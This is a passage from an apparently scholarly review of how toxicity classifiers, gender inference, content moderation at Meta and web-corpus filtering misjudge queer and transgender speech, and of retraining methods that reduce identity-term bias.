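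The team's later work on reclaimed slurs makes some bias likely, but it doesn't provide the missing error rates because the researchers selected the tweets for their high Detoxify scores.

The finding about replies is just as uncertain. The researchers collected 95,381 replies to 100 users from each group. If many replies to non-binary users come from queer friends who write as they do, a biased classifier would overrate the toxicity of both the users' posts and the replies. Replies that merely mention being gay or trans could also score too high. But Detoxify may miss misgendering and other abuse that contains no rude words, so non-binary users could be receiving more abuse than the scores suggest.

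The difference between users with binary and non-binary pronouns was highly statistically significant, but the test accounts only for chance and does not rule out bias in the classifier. The test also appears to treat the tweets as independent, although they come from only 4,051 people, so a few users who swear a lot could affect a group's result.

Another finding comes from direct counts, so errors by the toxicity classifier Detoxify cannot distort it. The median "he" user received an average of 2.5 likes per tweet, compared with 1.1 for the median "he/they/xe" user. The groups with rarer pronouns also had fewer followers, although they were about as active.

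To find out whether non-binary users really write more toxic tweets, someone would have to label a random sample from each group by hand. Dorn and colleagues propose comparing toxicity detectors with human and expert judgments.

### Guessing gender from a name

Dorn and colleagues at least relied on what people wrote about themselves. Many other researchers guess people's gender, most often from first names. The usual tools look up a name in records such as a national register of births. If 77% of the people called Leslie in the records are women, these tools label every Leslie a woman and mislabel 23% of them.

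Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, checked such guesses against the self-reported gender of authors in the social sciences. They surveyed 19,924 people. The most popular tool, genderize.io, was wrong about 4.6% of them overall, but the errors were very uneven:

- It misclassified women 3.5 times as often as men.
- It misclassified 43% of Chinese women, compared with 13% of Chinese men.
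- It misclassified 57% of transgender people.
- It misclassified every non-binary person, because "man" and "woman" were its only possible answers.

The last two figures overlap because 92% of the transgender people whom the tool misclassified were also non-binary. This leaves about four errors among roughly 46 transgender men and women, or about 10%. In this sample, the tool therefore misclassified transgender people mainly because it had no category for many of them.

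Non-binary people made up less than 1% of the sample, so misclassifying all of them added less than one point to the overall error rate. No statistical correction can recover them afterwards, because the recall and false positive rate for "non-binary" are both zero and the Rogan-Gladen formula therefore gives zero divided by zero. In a study of online abuse, their posts and the replies they receive would be counted in the figures for men and women.

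Guessing gender from names can still make sense when researchers study how strangers perceive someone. A harasser who sees only the name "Emily" reacts to the gender it suggests, whatever Emily's own gender is. Lockhart and colleagues accept the method for this purpose. They also recommend using the gender probabilities for each name to estimate totals, so that 100 people called Leslie count as 77 women instead of 100.

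### Guessing from behavior, photographs and writing style

Platforms also infer their users' gender. Twitter did so from information such as account details, cookies and the links people clicked. In May 2020, Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues asked 109 Twitter users to look up the gender that Twitter had recorded for them (*A little bird told me your gender*, 2021). The recorded gender was wrong for 21 of them, or 19%. Excluding the roughly one in seven respondents who had told Twitter their gender, or thought they had, raises the error rate to 22%.

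Twitter had misclassified the gender of 6 of 24 gay men but only 2 of 25 straight men. The researchers took this as confirmation that Twitter feminized gay men, but the sample is too small to confirm it, because a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Twitter was also wrong about all three non-binary respondents mentioned in the paper's text, although the table lists four. The survey spread through the researchers' own Twitter contacts, so it shows that such errors happened but not how common they were.

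Profile photographs are no better as evidence of gender. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund point out in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (2022) that programs that guess gender from faces treat the body as the source of gender, and that commercial ones misclassify dark-skinned women more often. Many people also use a picture of something other than their own face.

Writing style is a particularly poor basis for inferring gender in research on speech. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues cite programs that identified Twitter users' gender from their tweets with 62% to 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing between two equal groups. If errors are random, even 80% accuracy would shrink a real difference of five points between equally large groups of men and women to three points.

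The errors are probably not random, because the program uses the same text that the researcher wants to study. If it labels people who swear as men, a study based on its labels will find that men swear more. Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, describes similar circular reasoning in a study of 1,000 Twitter users. The researchers in that study inferred users' gender from signs such as links to sororities, fraternities and hygiene products, then trained a program to predict that gender from tweets.

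Starting with two categories also hides variety within them. *Gender and Variation in Social Media* (2012) grouped Twitter users by the words they used. Many of the groups were mostly one gender, but some of these had a style that contradicted the average for that gender. A program trained on the averages would tend to misclassify people in those groups.

### What self-description adds and leaves out

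Larson recommends self-identification as the "gold standard" for assigning gender. It respects people's own account of themselves, and it is the only method discussed here that can identify non-binary people. But it depends on the options people are given. A transgender or non-binary person who can choose only "male" or "female" may pick one, skip the question or leave the site, and researchers will not be able to tell from the data which happened.

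An open text box avoids this problem, but the researcher then has to group the answers. Larson used one with law students, who gave eight labels. He combined them into "Gender F" and "Gender M" and explained how. He concedes that the result was still binary, although readers could see his decision and criticize it.

Pronouns in a profile are an incomplete form of self-description. In the Covid-19 collection, "she" profiles outnumbered "he" profiles by more than two to one, so the men who list pronouns are probably not typical of men on Twitter. The researchers therefore compared non-binary people who list pronouns with an unusual group of men and women. People who fear harassment may leave their pronouns out, which would remove some of the most likely targets of abuse from the sample. People may also change their pronouns, and the researchers recorded each profile when its owner first appeared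 in the collection but gathered tweets up to September 2022, in some cases more than two years later.

### Research on gender bias that does not define gender

These problems would be easier to spot if researchers said what they meant by gender. In 2020 and 2021, Devinney and colleagues read 176 papers on gender bias in language technology.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Considered only men and women | 94% | 82% |
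| Left the definition of gender implicit | 49% | 48% |
| Included transgender people in theory and method | 1 paper | 7 papers |

The researchers collected the two sets of papers differently, which may explain part of the improvement. About a fifth of the papers in the first round and a third in the second acknowledged that gender is not binary but used a binary method. Some cited compatibility with existing datasets, so one binary dataset can lead to many binary studies.

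Other assumptions were less visible. Several papers used a list of "gender words" that included "uterus" and "testosterone", although some men have a uterus. Others treated "he gave birth" as meaningless or false, although some trans men give birth.

This matters for toxicity research because such papers supply the usual tests for bias. A common test compares a system's error rates for men and women. A classifier could pass it perfectly and still wrongly flag three times as many harmless tweets by "he/they/xe" users as by "she" users, which would explain the pronoun study's results.

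Devinney and colleagues ask researchers to state their theory of gender and check that their method matches it. When they checked their own news data, they found that the category for people who were neither men nor women contained mostly mixed groups. They then collected other texts in which non-binary people appeared. Larson adds that researchers should use gender as a variable only when their question requires it.

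### When the instrument changes

A researcher who defines gender carefully can still get a false result if the toxicity scores change between measurements. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users a version number to cite or a complete record of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in their 2026 review that used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models. When researchers scored the same prompts again with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%.

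Someone who measured abuse of transgender people with the older version and again with the newer one could have reported a large drop in abuse that never happened. The 49% figure applies only to this collection, and the effect would vary with the texts. Retraining can also affect groups unequally. If it reduces false alarms for "gay" but not for "queer", people who use "gay" will seem to have become more polite than people who use "queer".

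Comparisons between languages have a similar problem. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, so researchers who use it to compare debates about gender in several countries could wrongly conclude that the debate in Germany is more toxic.

People outside Jigsaw can measure how much Perspective overrates the toxicity of queer speech, but they cannot tell whether the cause is the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments, because Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were.

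After December 31, 2026, researchers will not be able to measure new gaps either. Until then, researchers who still have the texts from an old study can score them again and save the results. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The release contains only scores and record numbers, so users have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some of the posts may no longer exist.

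This archive can help correct earlier research. Many of the datasets have human labels, which researchers can use to estimate how often Perspective wrongly flagged posts about a particular group. But these estimates apply only to the version of Perspective that produced the archived scores. A study from 2019 used an earlier version, whose error rates may have been quite different.

### What should replace Perspective

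For new projects, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open models whose exact version anyone can download and keep. Researchers who use a general language model to label text should publish the prompt and settings. They should use the archived scores only for comparison with the past.

For the longer term, they set out ten requirements for a successor. It should have numbered versions, a stated definition of what it measures and separate results for each language. Its scores should reflect how far people agree that a text is toxic and take into account who is speaking to whom. Outsiders should be able to inspect its training data and annotation rules, and independent auditors should test it continually. Affected communities should help to define toxicity, with their disagreements left visible. The tool should be independent of the companies whose products it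 evaluates and have several funders, so that it can continue if one withdraws.

Numbered versions are the easiest of these to provide, and they would prevent false trends caused by retraining. They would not have helped the pronoun study, because fixing a classifier's version does not remove its bias. For research on gender, a successor would also need published recall and false positive rates for each group of authors. Measuring these rates requires labeled posts by people who have stated their gender, including enough non-binary people to keep the margin of error small.

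Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that a tool with information about speakers, targets and annotators would hold more personal data about the people it is meant to help, who are especially vulnerable if that data leaks. They name funding as the other main obstacle, since research grants end long before such a tool stops needing maintenance. They ask three scholarly associations in computing and communication to set up a permanent working group with its own funding, but they have not estimated what the work would cost.

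## From classifier errors to lost posts and lost training text

A laboratory test can show that a classifier would flag a harmless post, but platforms also use image scans, complaints, written rules and sometimes human moderators to decide what to delete. Errors like those in the tests may therefore explain much or little of what users lose.

### Who loses posts and accounts

For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 American adults in fall 2020 whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. They recruited extra transgender, Black and conservative participants, among others, to make the groups large enough to compare.

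| Comparison | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender and cisgender | 46% and 26% | 19% and 10% |
| Conservative and moderate | 34% and 25% | 21% and 10% |
| Black and white | no significant difference | 16% and 10% |

After adjustment for age, race, politics and other characteristics, the odds of losing content were 3.2 times as high for transgender participants as for others (95% interval 2.1 to 5.1). Being lesbian, gay, bisexual or queer made no clear difference (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.79 to 1.74). This second result is hard to reconcile with identity-term bias as the main cause, because classifiers in laboratory tests overreacted to "gay" as well as to "transgender", but the interval includes a moderate effect.

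A second survey asked people what they had lost. The researchers sorted the answers of 207 participants who were transgender, conservative, Black, or more than one of these.

| Kind of content lost | Transgender (66 people) | Conservative (70) | Black (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed as "adult" but within the site's rules | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men | 10 | 1 | 7 |
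| Racial justice or racism | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Clear misinformation | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| A slur the author used for themselves | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Many of the transgender participants' examples involved pictures. Tumblr removed a selfie by someone who had taped their chest flat, and another user lost videos of their cats. Only three reports involved reclaimed slurs, which cause some of the worst errors in laboratory tests.

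Haimson and colleagues conclude that conservatives mostly lost posts that broke the rules, while transgender and Black people mostly lost posts that followed them or fell into a gray area. This conclusion depends on the researchers' judgment of posts they knew only from participants' descriptions. One participant had posted "Men are trash" about being sexually assaulted, and the researchers put the post in the gray area. Someone who thinks hostility toward men and toward women should count equally might call it hate speech. The researchers state that they are all politically liberal and that they tried to set participants' politics aside.

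Self-report has other limits. Nobody checked that the removals happened, and the wording leaves out people who accepted a removal as fair. Users also have to guess why a post disappeared, and Mayworm et al. describe the "folk theories" they form. About 23% of those who had lost content blamed a volunteer moderator rather than the platform, and 14% did not know who was responsible.

The survey also did not measure how much people post. If a platform wrongly removes one harmless post in a thousand, someone who writes 200 posts a year has an 18% chance of losing at least one, and someone who writes 600 has a 45% chance. A group that posts more will report more removals even if the platform treats every post alike.

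A platform may also suspend one group more often because its members behave differently. Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm* describes a *Nature* study of 9,000 politically active Twitter users. Twitter suspended Trump supporters more often than Biden supporters, but the Trump supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. To show unfair treatment of transgender users, researchers would similarly need to compare what people posted with what the platform removed.

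### Looser rules and automated reviewers at Meta

In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on speech about gender and sexuality. Its hateful conduct policy generally bans calling a protected group mentally ill, but the revised version allows such claims when they are based on gender or sexual orientation. Meta cited political and religious debate as the reason for the exception. WYSU (2025), an American public radio station, reported that the company was removing various safeguards to allow less restrained speech.

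A rule can affect users even when the classifier makes no errors. Under Meta's changed rule, a post that calls transgender people mentally ill can now stay up because the classifier applies the rule correctly. A researcher with a broader definition of hate speech would still count the post as a false negative.

Meta also adjusted its automated filters to reduce wrongful removals. According to TechRound, Meta reported that bullying made up 0.07–0.08% of content views on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, up from 0.06–0.07%. Violent and graphic content rose to about 0.09%, an increase Meta attributed partly to the adjusted filters. These figures do not show whether abuse of transgender people increased.

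TechRound also reports that by early 2025, large language models were already taking some apparently harmless posts out of Meta's moderation queues. According to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), AI was doing half of the company's content review by June 2026. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that the models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If those reviewers had often misjudged queer posts, the models could have learned to do the same. Meta has also told employees to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, so test results for one model may not apply to the system in use later.

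### The suspensions of 2026

Complaints about lost accounts grew that summer and were not limited to LGBTQ people. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only through more AI.

By September, leather bars and queer nonprofits in San Francisco were losing Instagram pages with tens of thousands of followers. Jimenez Larios (2026) found in *Leather bars have a bone to pick with Meta's moderation machine* that some pages came back within a day and others after a public outcry, but some never returned. The owners were especially worried because a street fair that weekend was expected to bring more than 200,000 people to the neighborhood. The Advocate's *Meta had to be shamed into restoring queer club pages* (2026) describes gay clubs that got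 their accounts back only after politicians and the media intervened. In October, bars in Austin and Orlando also reported suspensions.

In November, the advocacy groups GLAAD, All Out and Repro Uncensored started a petition asking Meta to restore wrongly suspended accounts and make its moderation more transparent. A GLAAD spokesperson said that Meta knew about a "harmful flaw in its moderation systems" and that restoring accounts afterwards was not enough, according to The Advocate's *GLAAD launches campaign urging Meta to stop censoring LGBTQ+ accounts* (2026). Meta suspended hundreds of LGBTQ accounts, according to the petition, All Out's *Hey Meta*. Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* reports that Repro Uncensored counted more than fifty in a single week, and that reproductive health, pro-Palestinian and anti-fascist accounts also disappeared.

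These counts show that many LGBTQ accounts went down, but not that Meta suspended them at a higher rate than others. If LGBTQ venues, groups and creators had 300,000 accounts, and Meta wrongly suspended one account in a thousand regardless of subject, about 300 of theirs would disappear without any bias. A fair comparison would require the number of similar accounts that stayed up and the suspension rate for other accounts, such as those of straight nightclubs.

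A small bias in classifying posts could produce a large bias in suspensions. For example, a platform might suspend any account with at least five flagged posts out of 200. If its classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts and the errors are independent, about 5% of harmless accounts would be suspended. If it wrongly flags 4% of a gay bar's harmless posts, four times that rate, the bar's chance of suspension would be about 90%, roughly 17 times as high.

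Meta's published reply is about its AI moderation in general, not the petition. Dupré reports that Meta told the Guardian that the same rules apply to everyone and that claims of enforcement based on "political affiliation or advocacy are baseless". It also cited the tests in which its AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers.

Even if the 13% figure is right, AI systems could still make more mistakes about LGBTQ accounts than human reviewers do. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 20 of them about LGBTQ accounts, and AI systems make 870 on the same material, 60 of them about LGBTQ accounts. The total would fall by 13%, but mistakes about LGBTQ accounts would triple. Meta would have to publish results by group to rule this out.

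### Telling the causes apart

At least five things could cause a platform to remove harmless queer content, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | What might happen | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | It treats "gay" or a reclaimed slur as abuse | The same post survives without the word |
| Image or nudity filter | It mistakes a chest after surgery for sexual content | The same photo fails with any caption |
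| Mass reporting | Hostile users file many complaints | A burst of reports comes before the removal |
| Human decision | A moderator misreads a joke between friends | The log names a human decision, and other reviewers disagree with it |
| Written policy | The rule itself bans the post | Careful reviewers agree that the post breaks the rule |

The evidence from Haimson and colleagues best fits removals by image filters, at least for transgender users in 2020. *Transgender and nonbinary social media users experience disproportionate content removals* (Hindi, 2024) describes Instagram's removal of posts that showed two transgender users without shirts. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked for public comments on the case in 2022. Even a text classifier that handled every identity term correctly would not have prevented a removal based on the photographs.

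Only three of the 207 survey answers mention mass reporting, but this is probably an undercount because users often cannot see who reported them. For the bars, an image filter is a plausible cause because of their photographs of drag shows and leather events. However, a language model may classify pictures and captions together, in which case removing one word or one photo would not fully separate the effect of the text from that of the image.

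The most useful data would be Meta's records of each removal, including the classifier scores, user reports, the rule applied and any human decision. Reviewers could then judge a random sample of removed posts and posts left up from different groups. The timing of suspensions would also help, because if suspensions of gay bars' accounts rose in each country just after Meta introduced a new model there, the model would be the likely cause.

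Companies can do this kind of analysis. According to reports cited by Haimson and colleagues, Facebook researchers found in 2019 that a proposed automated system for Instagram was 50% more likely to disable Black users' accounts than white users'. Managers stopped the research, and Facebook later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias.

### What appeals and public disclosures reveal

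Successful appeals show that a platform makes mistakes, but not how many. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suspensions are wrong, 40 of those 100 account owners appeal, and 20 succeed. The restored accounts reveal only a fifth of the errors. If a model that tends to make the same mistakes decides the appeals, the count will be even lower. Public pressure also distorts the count, because a club with political connections is more likely to get its page back than a teenager with 80 followers.

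Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) covers enforcement in the second half of 2025. On that schedule, figures for fall 2026 will not appear until 2027. They will also be of limited use for this question if they are sorted by type of violation rather than by who posted.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give users a reason for each removal and to send a copy of that reason to a public database. Each entry lists the law or rule the platform applied and records whether automation found the post and whether it made the decision. Platforms must also publish error rates for their automated systems and the outcomes of complaints.

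These disclosures can help separate decisions made under nudity rules from those made under hate speech rules, and automated decisions from human ones. But the database contains neither the posts nor the gender or sexual orientation of the people who wrote them, so nobody can use it to calculate how often the platform wrongly removes posts by transgender people. It also covers only users in the EU, which excludes the bars in San Francisco, Austin and Orlando. The act lets approved researchers request internal data, which would be more useful, although linking removals to gender identity creates privacy risks.

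Research on European policy has not filled this gap. A report from the DSA Observatory (2023) mentions "clear evidence" that excessive removals disproportionately harm marginalized groups, but one of the two sources it cites for this is the survey by Haimson and colleagues. The report also covers downranking and shadowbanning, in which a platform shows a post to fewer people without removing it. Surveys probably miss much of this because users may never notice that it has happened to their posts.

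### Text that language models never see

Developers also use filters to select the text they train language models on. A post that is filtered out this way stays up, and the person who wrote it usually never finds out.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a collection of English web pages that Google used to train its T5 models. C4's makers had discarded every page containing any word on a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep them out of search suggestions. The list includes slurs and "porn", but also "sex", so the filter could remove a page of medical advice because of one word.

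To see what the list removed, Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without it:

| Version of C4 | Pages | Words and punctuation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| With the word list | 365 million | 156 billion |

The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. Removed pages averaged about 1,400 words and punctuation marks, compared with about 430 for the rest. This is expected because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

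The researchers sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law, religion and infant care. Dodge and colleagues then measured how strongly removal was associated with mentions of 22 identities, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ P(removed | page mentions the group) / P(removed) ]

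A value above zero means the list removes pages about the group more often than pages in general. Words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian" and "gay", had the highest values.

When the researchers read samples of 50 removed pages, they found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. So most of the removed pages were probably ones that C4's makers wanted to exclude. There is a reasonable argument for removing those, since a model trained on mostly pornographic text about lesbians would represent them in a badly distorted way. But a word list also removes pages about same-sex marriage, which a better filter would keep.

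The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% in white-aligned English. A program trained on tweets guessed each page's dialect, so these figures are less certain than the page counts.

Dodge and colleagues predict that models trained on text filtered with the word list will work poorly for minorities, but they did not test this by training models with and without the filter. The filtering affected T5's vocabulary, which its makers built from the remaining text. T5 has no single unit for "sex", so it splits the word into "s" and "ex".

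### What detoxifying a model does to harmless text

Direct evidence of damage comes from research on detoxification, a related technique in which developers adjust a trained model to make it less likely to generate abuse. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four versions of the technique to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. One version trained the model further on harmless comments, two steered its word choice as it generated text, and the fourth generated ten answers and kept the least toxic. All four relied on labels from Civil Comments.

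They measured the effect with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text. If a model gives the N words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ )

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The researchers wanted detoxified models to become worse at predicting toxic tweets but remain good at predicting harmless ones.

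One of the steering methods raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". This means that the typical probability the model assigned to the correct next word fell to 48% of its former value for the first set and 23% for the second.

The two sets contain different tweets, so subject matter or style could explain some of the gap. The dialect comparison is better controlled, because each tweet in African American English had an equivalent in white-aligned English. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African American English tweets. At the strongest setting of another method, this ratio reached almost 400, although a model altered that heavily would have little practical use.

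Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare the models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets. Detoxification reduced toxicity, but the continuations went off topic more often when the tweet was in African American English. The crowdworkers did not rate continuations of tweets about gay or transgender people, so the only evidence for those groups is perplexity.

The researchers blame the labels, which link minority identities and dialects with toxicity. This explanation fits what Dixon and colleagues found in Wikipedia comments, and several methods failed in the same way, which also supports it. A stronger test would repeat the experiment with labels that lack this link. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, and developers now use other training methods, so the measured size of these effects may not hold for current systems.

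### Filters in later open datasets

Later open datasets have used other filters, often ones that reject whole websites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million blocked domains, combined with a score for suspicious words in a page's address. This step does not check the page's text, so a page of medical advice can pass even if it contains the word "sex". But the filter removes every page on a blocked domain, including any harmless ones.

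*Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) identifies adult material with a list of about 3.7 million entries that schools usually use to restrict internet access. The list covers sites where users may post adult content, including several social networks. Harmless conversations between queer users on those networks could be treated as adult material because of what other people post there.

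*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) starts from the same school list and adds sites where too many pages contain banned expressions or the name of a dating site. Its makers set the thresholds to catch more harmful sites, accepting more false positives, and they acknowledge that their list blocks many harmless websites.

Other datasets use trained classifiers, such as the Dolma filter that flagged 7.8% of harmless sentences with queer slang. Even losing that share of sentences removes examples that a model needs to learn that a word can be used in a friendly way. Developers who later build a moderation tool on the model would then have to supply those examples themselves.

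To measure the loss in a newer dataset, researchers could repeat what Dodge and colleagues did with C4 and compare versions with and without the filter. They could also train a small model on each version and test both models on harmless queer text to see whether the missing pages make a difference.

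## Retraining classifiers to reduce bias

Developers can try to reduce identity-term bias by adding or altering training examples, making some examples count more than others, or penalizing the classifier during training for relying on a group's name. These methods often work well on artificial test sentences and usually reduce overall accuracy only slightly. Results on real posts are more mixed, and some of the methods make a classifier miss more abuse.

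### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues found that their classifier's training data had too few harmless comments with words such as "gay", so they added text from Wikipedia articles. They assumed this text was harmless, and 99.5% of the 1,000 samples they checked were. For each affected word, they added enough text to lower its share of toxic examples to the average for the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments because toxic comments tend to be short.

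Judging by the published word frequencies, most of the 4,620 examples the researchers added probably contained "gay". About 370 of the 640 original training comments with the word were toxic. Reducing that share to 9.6% would require about 3,200 more harmless examples containing it.

They trained the network ten times on each version of the data, including a control version with 4,620 random additions from Wikipedia articles.

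| Training data | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on template sentences | Average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 | about 15 points |
| With random additions | 0.957 | 0.946 | about 15 points |
| With targeted additions | 0.959 | 0.960 | about 10 points |

The last column is an estimate. The paper reports that the gaps for 51 terms sum to 74 before the additions and 53 after, but such a sum cannot exceed 51. The figures make sense if each is a total over all ten training runs.

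The random additions did not help, so the improvement came from the choice of words, not the extra data. The remaining gap of 10 points is large. Encyclopedia articles are also written very differently from online comments, so the network may have learned that "gay" is harmless in formal prose without learning the same about casual conversation.

### Swapping gendered words

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, worked on detectors trained on Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets, which can label "You are a good woman" as sexist. They tried three remedies:

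- **Gender swapping** adds a copy of each tweet that contains gendered words, with the male and female words exchanged and the label unchanged.
- **Debiased word vectors** replace the lists of numbers that represent words in the network with versions from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes.
- **Broader training** starts with 60,000 tweets labeled for abuse in general and continues with the sexist tweets.

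The researchers measured bias on 576 pairs of template sentences that differed only in gender. This table shows the results for one of their three types of network:

| Remedy | AUC on real tweets | AUC on templates | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.633 | 25 points | 30 points |
| Debiased vectors | 0.882 | 0.658 | 27 points | 27 points |
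| Swapping | 0.879 | 0.657 | 4 points | 4 points |
| Swapping and debiased vectors | 0.873 | 0.667 | 3 points | 1 point |
| Broader training | 0.874 | 0.761 | 18 points | 24 points |
| All three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 6 points | 8 points |

Swapping and debiased vectors together almost closed the gaps, but left the network about equally unreliable for both genders. Its AUC on the templates was 0.667, which means it still scored a harmless sentence above an abusive one a third of the time. Using all three remedies made it much more accurate on the templates but slightly less accurate on real tweets.

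Networks trained only on the 60,000 general tweets had false positive gaps of at most 4.5 points without any remedy. Park and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's size, balanced labels and systematic collection. Careful data collection may therefore prevent more bias than these remedies can remove.

Swapping also assumes that every word has a counterpart of the other gender. The researchers tested only male and female terms, and their method has no obvious swap for "non-binary".

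### Making some examples count more

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, leave the training texts unchanged and give each one a weight:

w = Q(y) / P(y | z)

Here y is a text's label and z is the set of identity terms in the text. P(y | z) is the share of training texts with those terms that have that label. Q(y) is the share that would have it if toxicity were unrelated to identity. The researchers set Q(y) to the label's share of the whole dataset.

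In the full set of Wikipedia comments, 57.4% of the 868 comments with "gay" were toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. The weights are 0.096 / 0.574 = 0.17 for a toxic comment with "gay" and 0.904 / 0.426 = 2.12 for a harmless one. With these weights, the 498 toxic comments count as 83 and the 370 harmless ones as 785, so the weighted share of toxic comments is 9.6%, as in the full set. The weights the researchers used also depend on a comment's length.

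On the Wikipedia data, weighting reduced the average false positive gap about as much as adding examples had, while AUC on ordinary comments fell from 0.960 to 0.956. With 1.8 million reader comments from Civil Comments, weighting lowered the average gap on template sentences from about 6 points to 0.2 and AUC on real comments from 0.928 to 0.922. Weighting needs no new text and works for dozens of groups at once, which would be impractical with swapping.

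The formula is designed to train classifiers for an imagined world in which comments about gay people are no more likely to be toxic than other comments. In reality, they may well be more likely to be toxic, because people attack gay people for being gay. The resulting classifier may therefore underestimate how toxic these comments are.

### Penalizing different scores for swapped sentences

Garg and colleagues changed the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. Their classifier first computes a raw score g, which can be any number, and converts it into a toxicity score f between 0 and 1. The new loss is

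loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

J is the usual penalty for predictions that differ from the label y. The added term penalizes any difference between the raw scores for a text x and for a version x′ with a different identity term, and λ sets the weight of this second penalty.

Suppose the training data contains "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight", both labeled harmless, and each serves as the swapped version of the other. The researchers published the scores their baseline gave these sentences and the scores after training with λ = 5. The other figures follow from those:

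| | Baseline | After training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity scores | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.14 and 0.14 |
| Raw scores | 3.89 and −3.89 | −1.82 and −1.82 |
| Penalty for disagreeing with the labels | 3.91 + 0.02 | 0.15 + 0.15 |
| Penalty for different scores | 5 × (7.78 + 7.78) | 0 |
| Total loss | 81.8 | 0.3 |

The second penalty depends only on the difference between the two sentences' scores, so it would also be zero if both scored 0.98. The labels determine how high the scores end up. The score for the sentence about straight people rose from 0.02 to 0.14 but stayed far below a threshold of 0.5.

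Two simpler methods did worse on this pair. Replacing every identity term with the same placeholder gave both sentences a score of 0.61, so the classifier wrongly flagged both instead of just one. Adding copies with swapped identity terms to the training data lowered the score for the sentence about gay people only to 0.82.

On short harmless comments, the penalty cut the average difference between swapped versions from 0.14 to 0.002 for the 35 terms used in training, and AUC on ordinary comments stayed at about 0.96. For terms left out of training, the difference fell only from 0.091 to 0.076, so a developer who forgets to list "non-binary" will probably leave most of the bias against that word in place.

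### Penalizing reliance on a group's name

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, penalize the influence of the identity term itself:

loss = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

L′ is the usual loss, and φ(w) is the importance of an identity term w. To estimate φ, the researchers hide the word and measure how much the raw score changes, averaging over many variations of the words around it. If "gay" raises the raw score by 3 on average, it adds 9α to the loss. Training pushes this influence toward zero but still lets the classifier use the rest of the sentence.

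Researchers trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. To measure false alarms, they used 12,500 New York Times articles that mention groups such as Muslims or gay people, assuming that none of the articles were hateful.

| Method | F1 on Gab posts | Hateful Gab posts caught | Articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.68 | 67% | 22% |
| Deleting the identity terms | 0.63 | 60% | 10% |
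| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 0.70 | 69% | 17% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 0.67 | 69% | 10% |

The strong penalty reduced false alarms as much as deleting the words did, without missing more hate. Results varied by several points between training runs, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance. On posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the strong penalty cut false alarms from about 8% to 5% and barely changed F1.

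### How equal scores can hide abuse

Some sentences, such as "That's so gay", are abusive only because of the group they name. A classifier that has learned to ignore the names of groups may classify such sentences as harmless.

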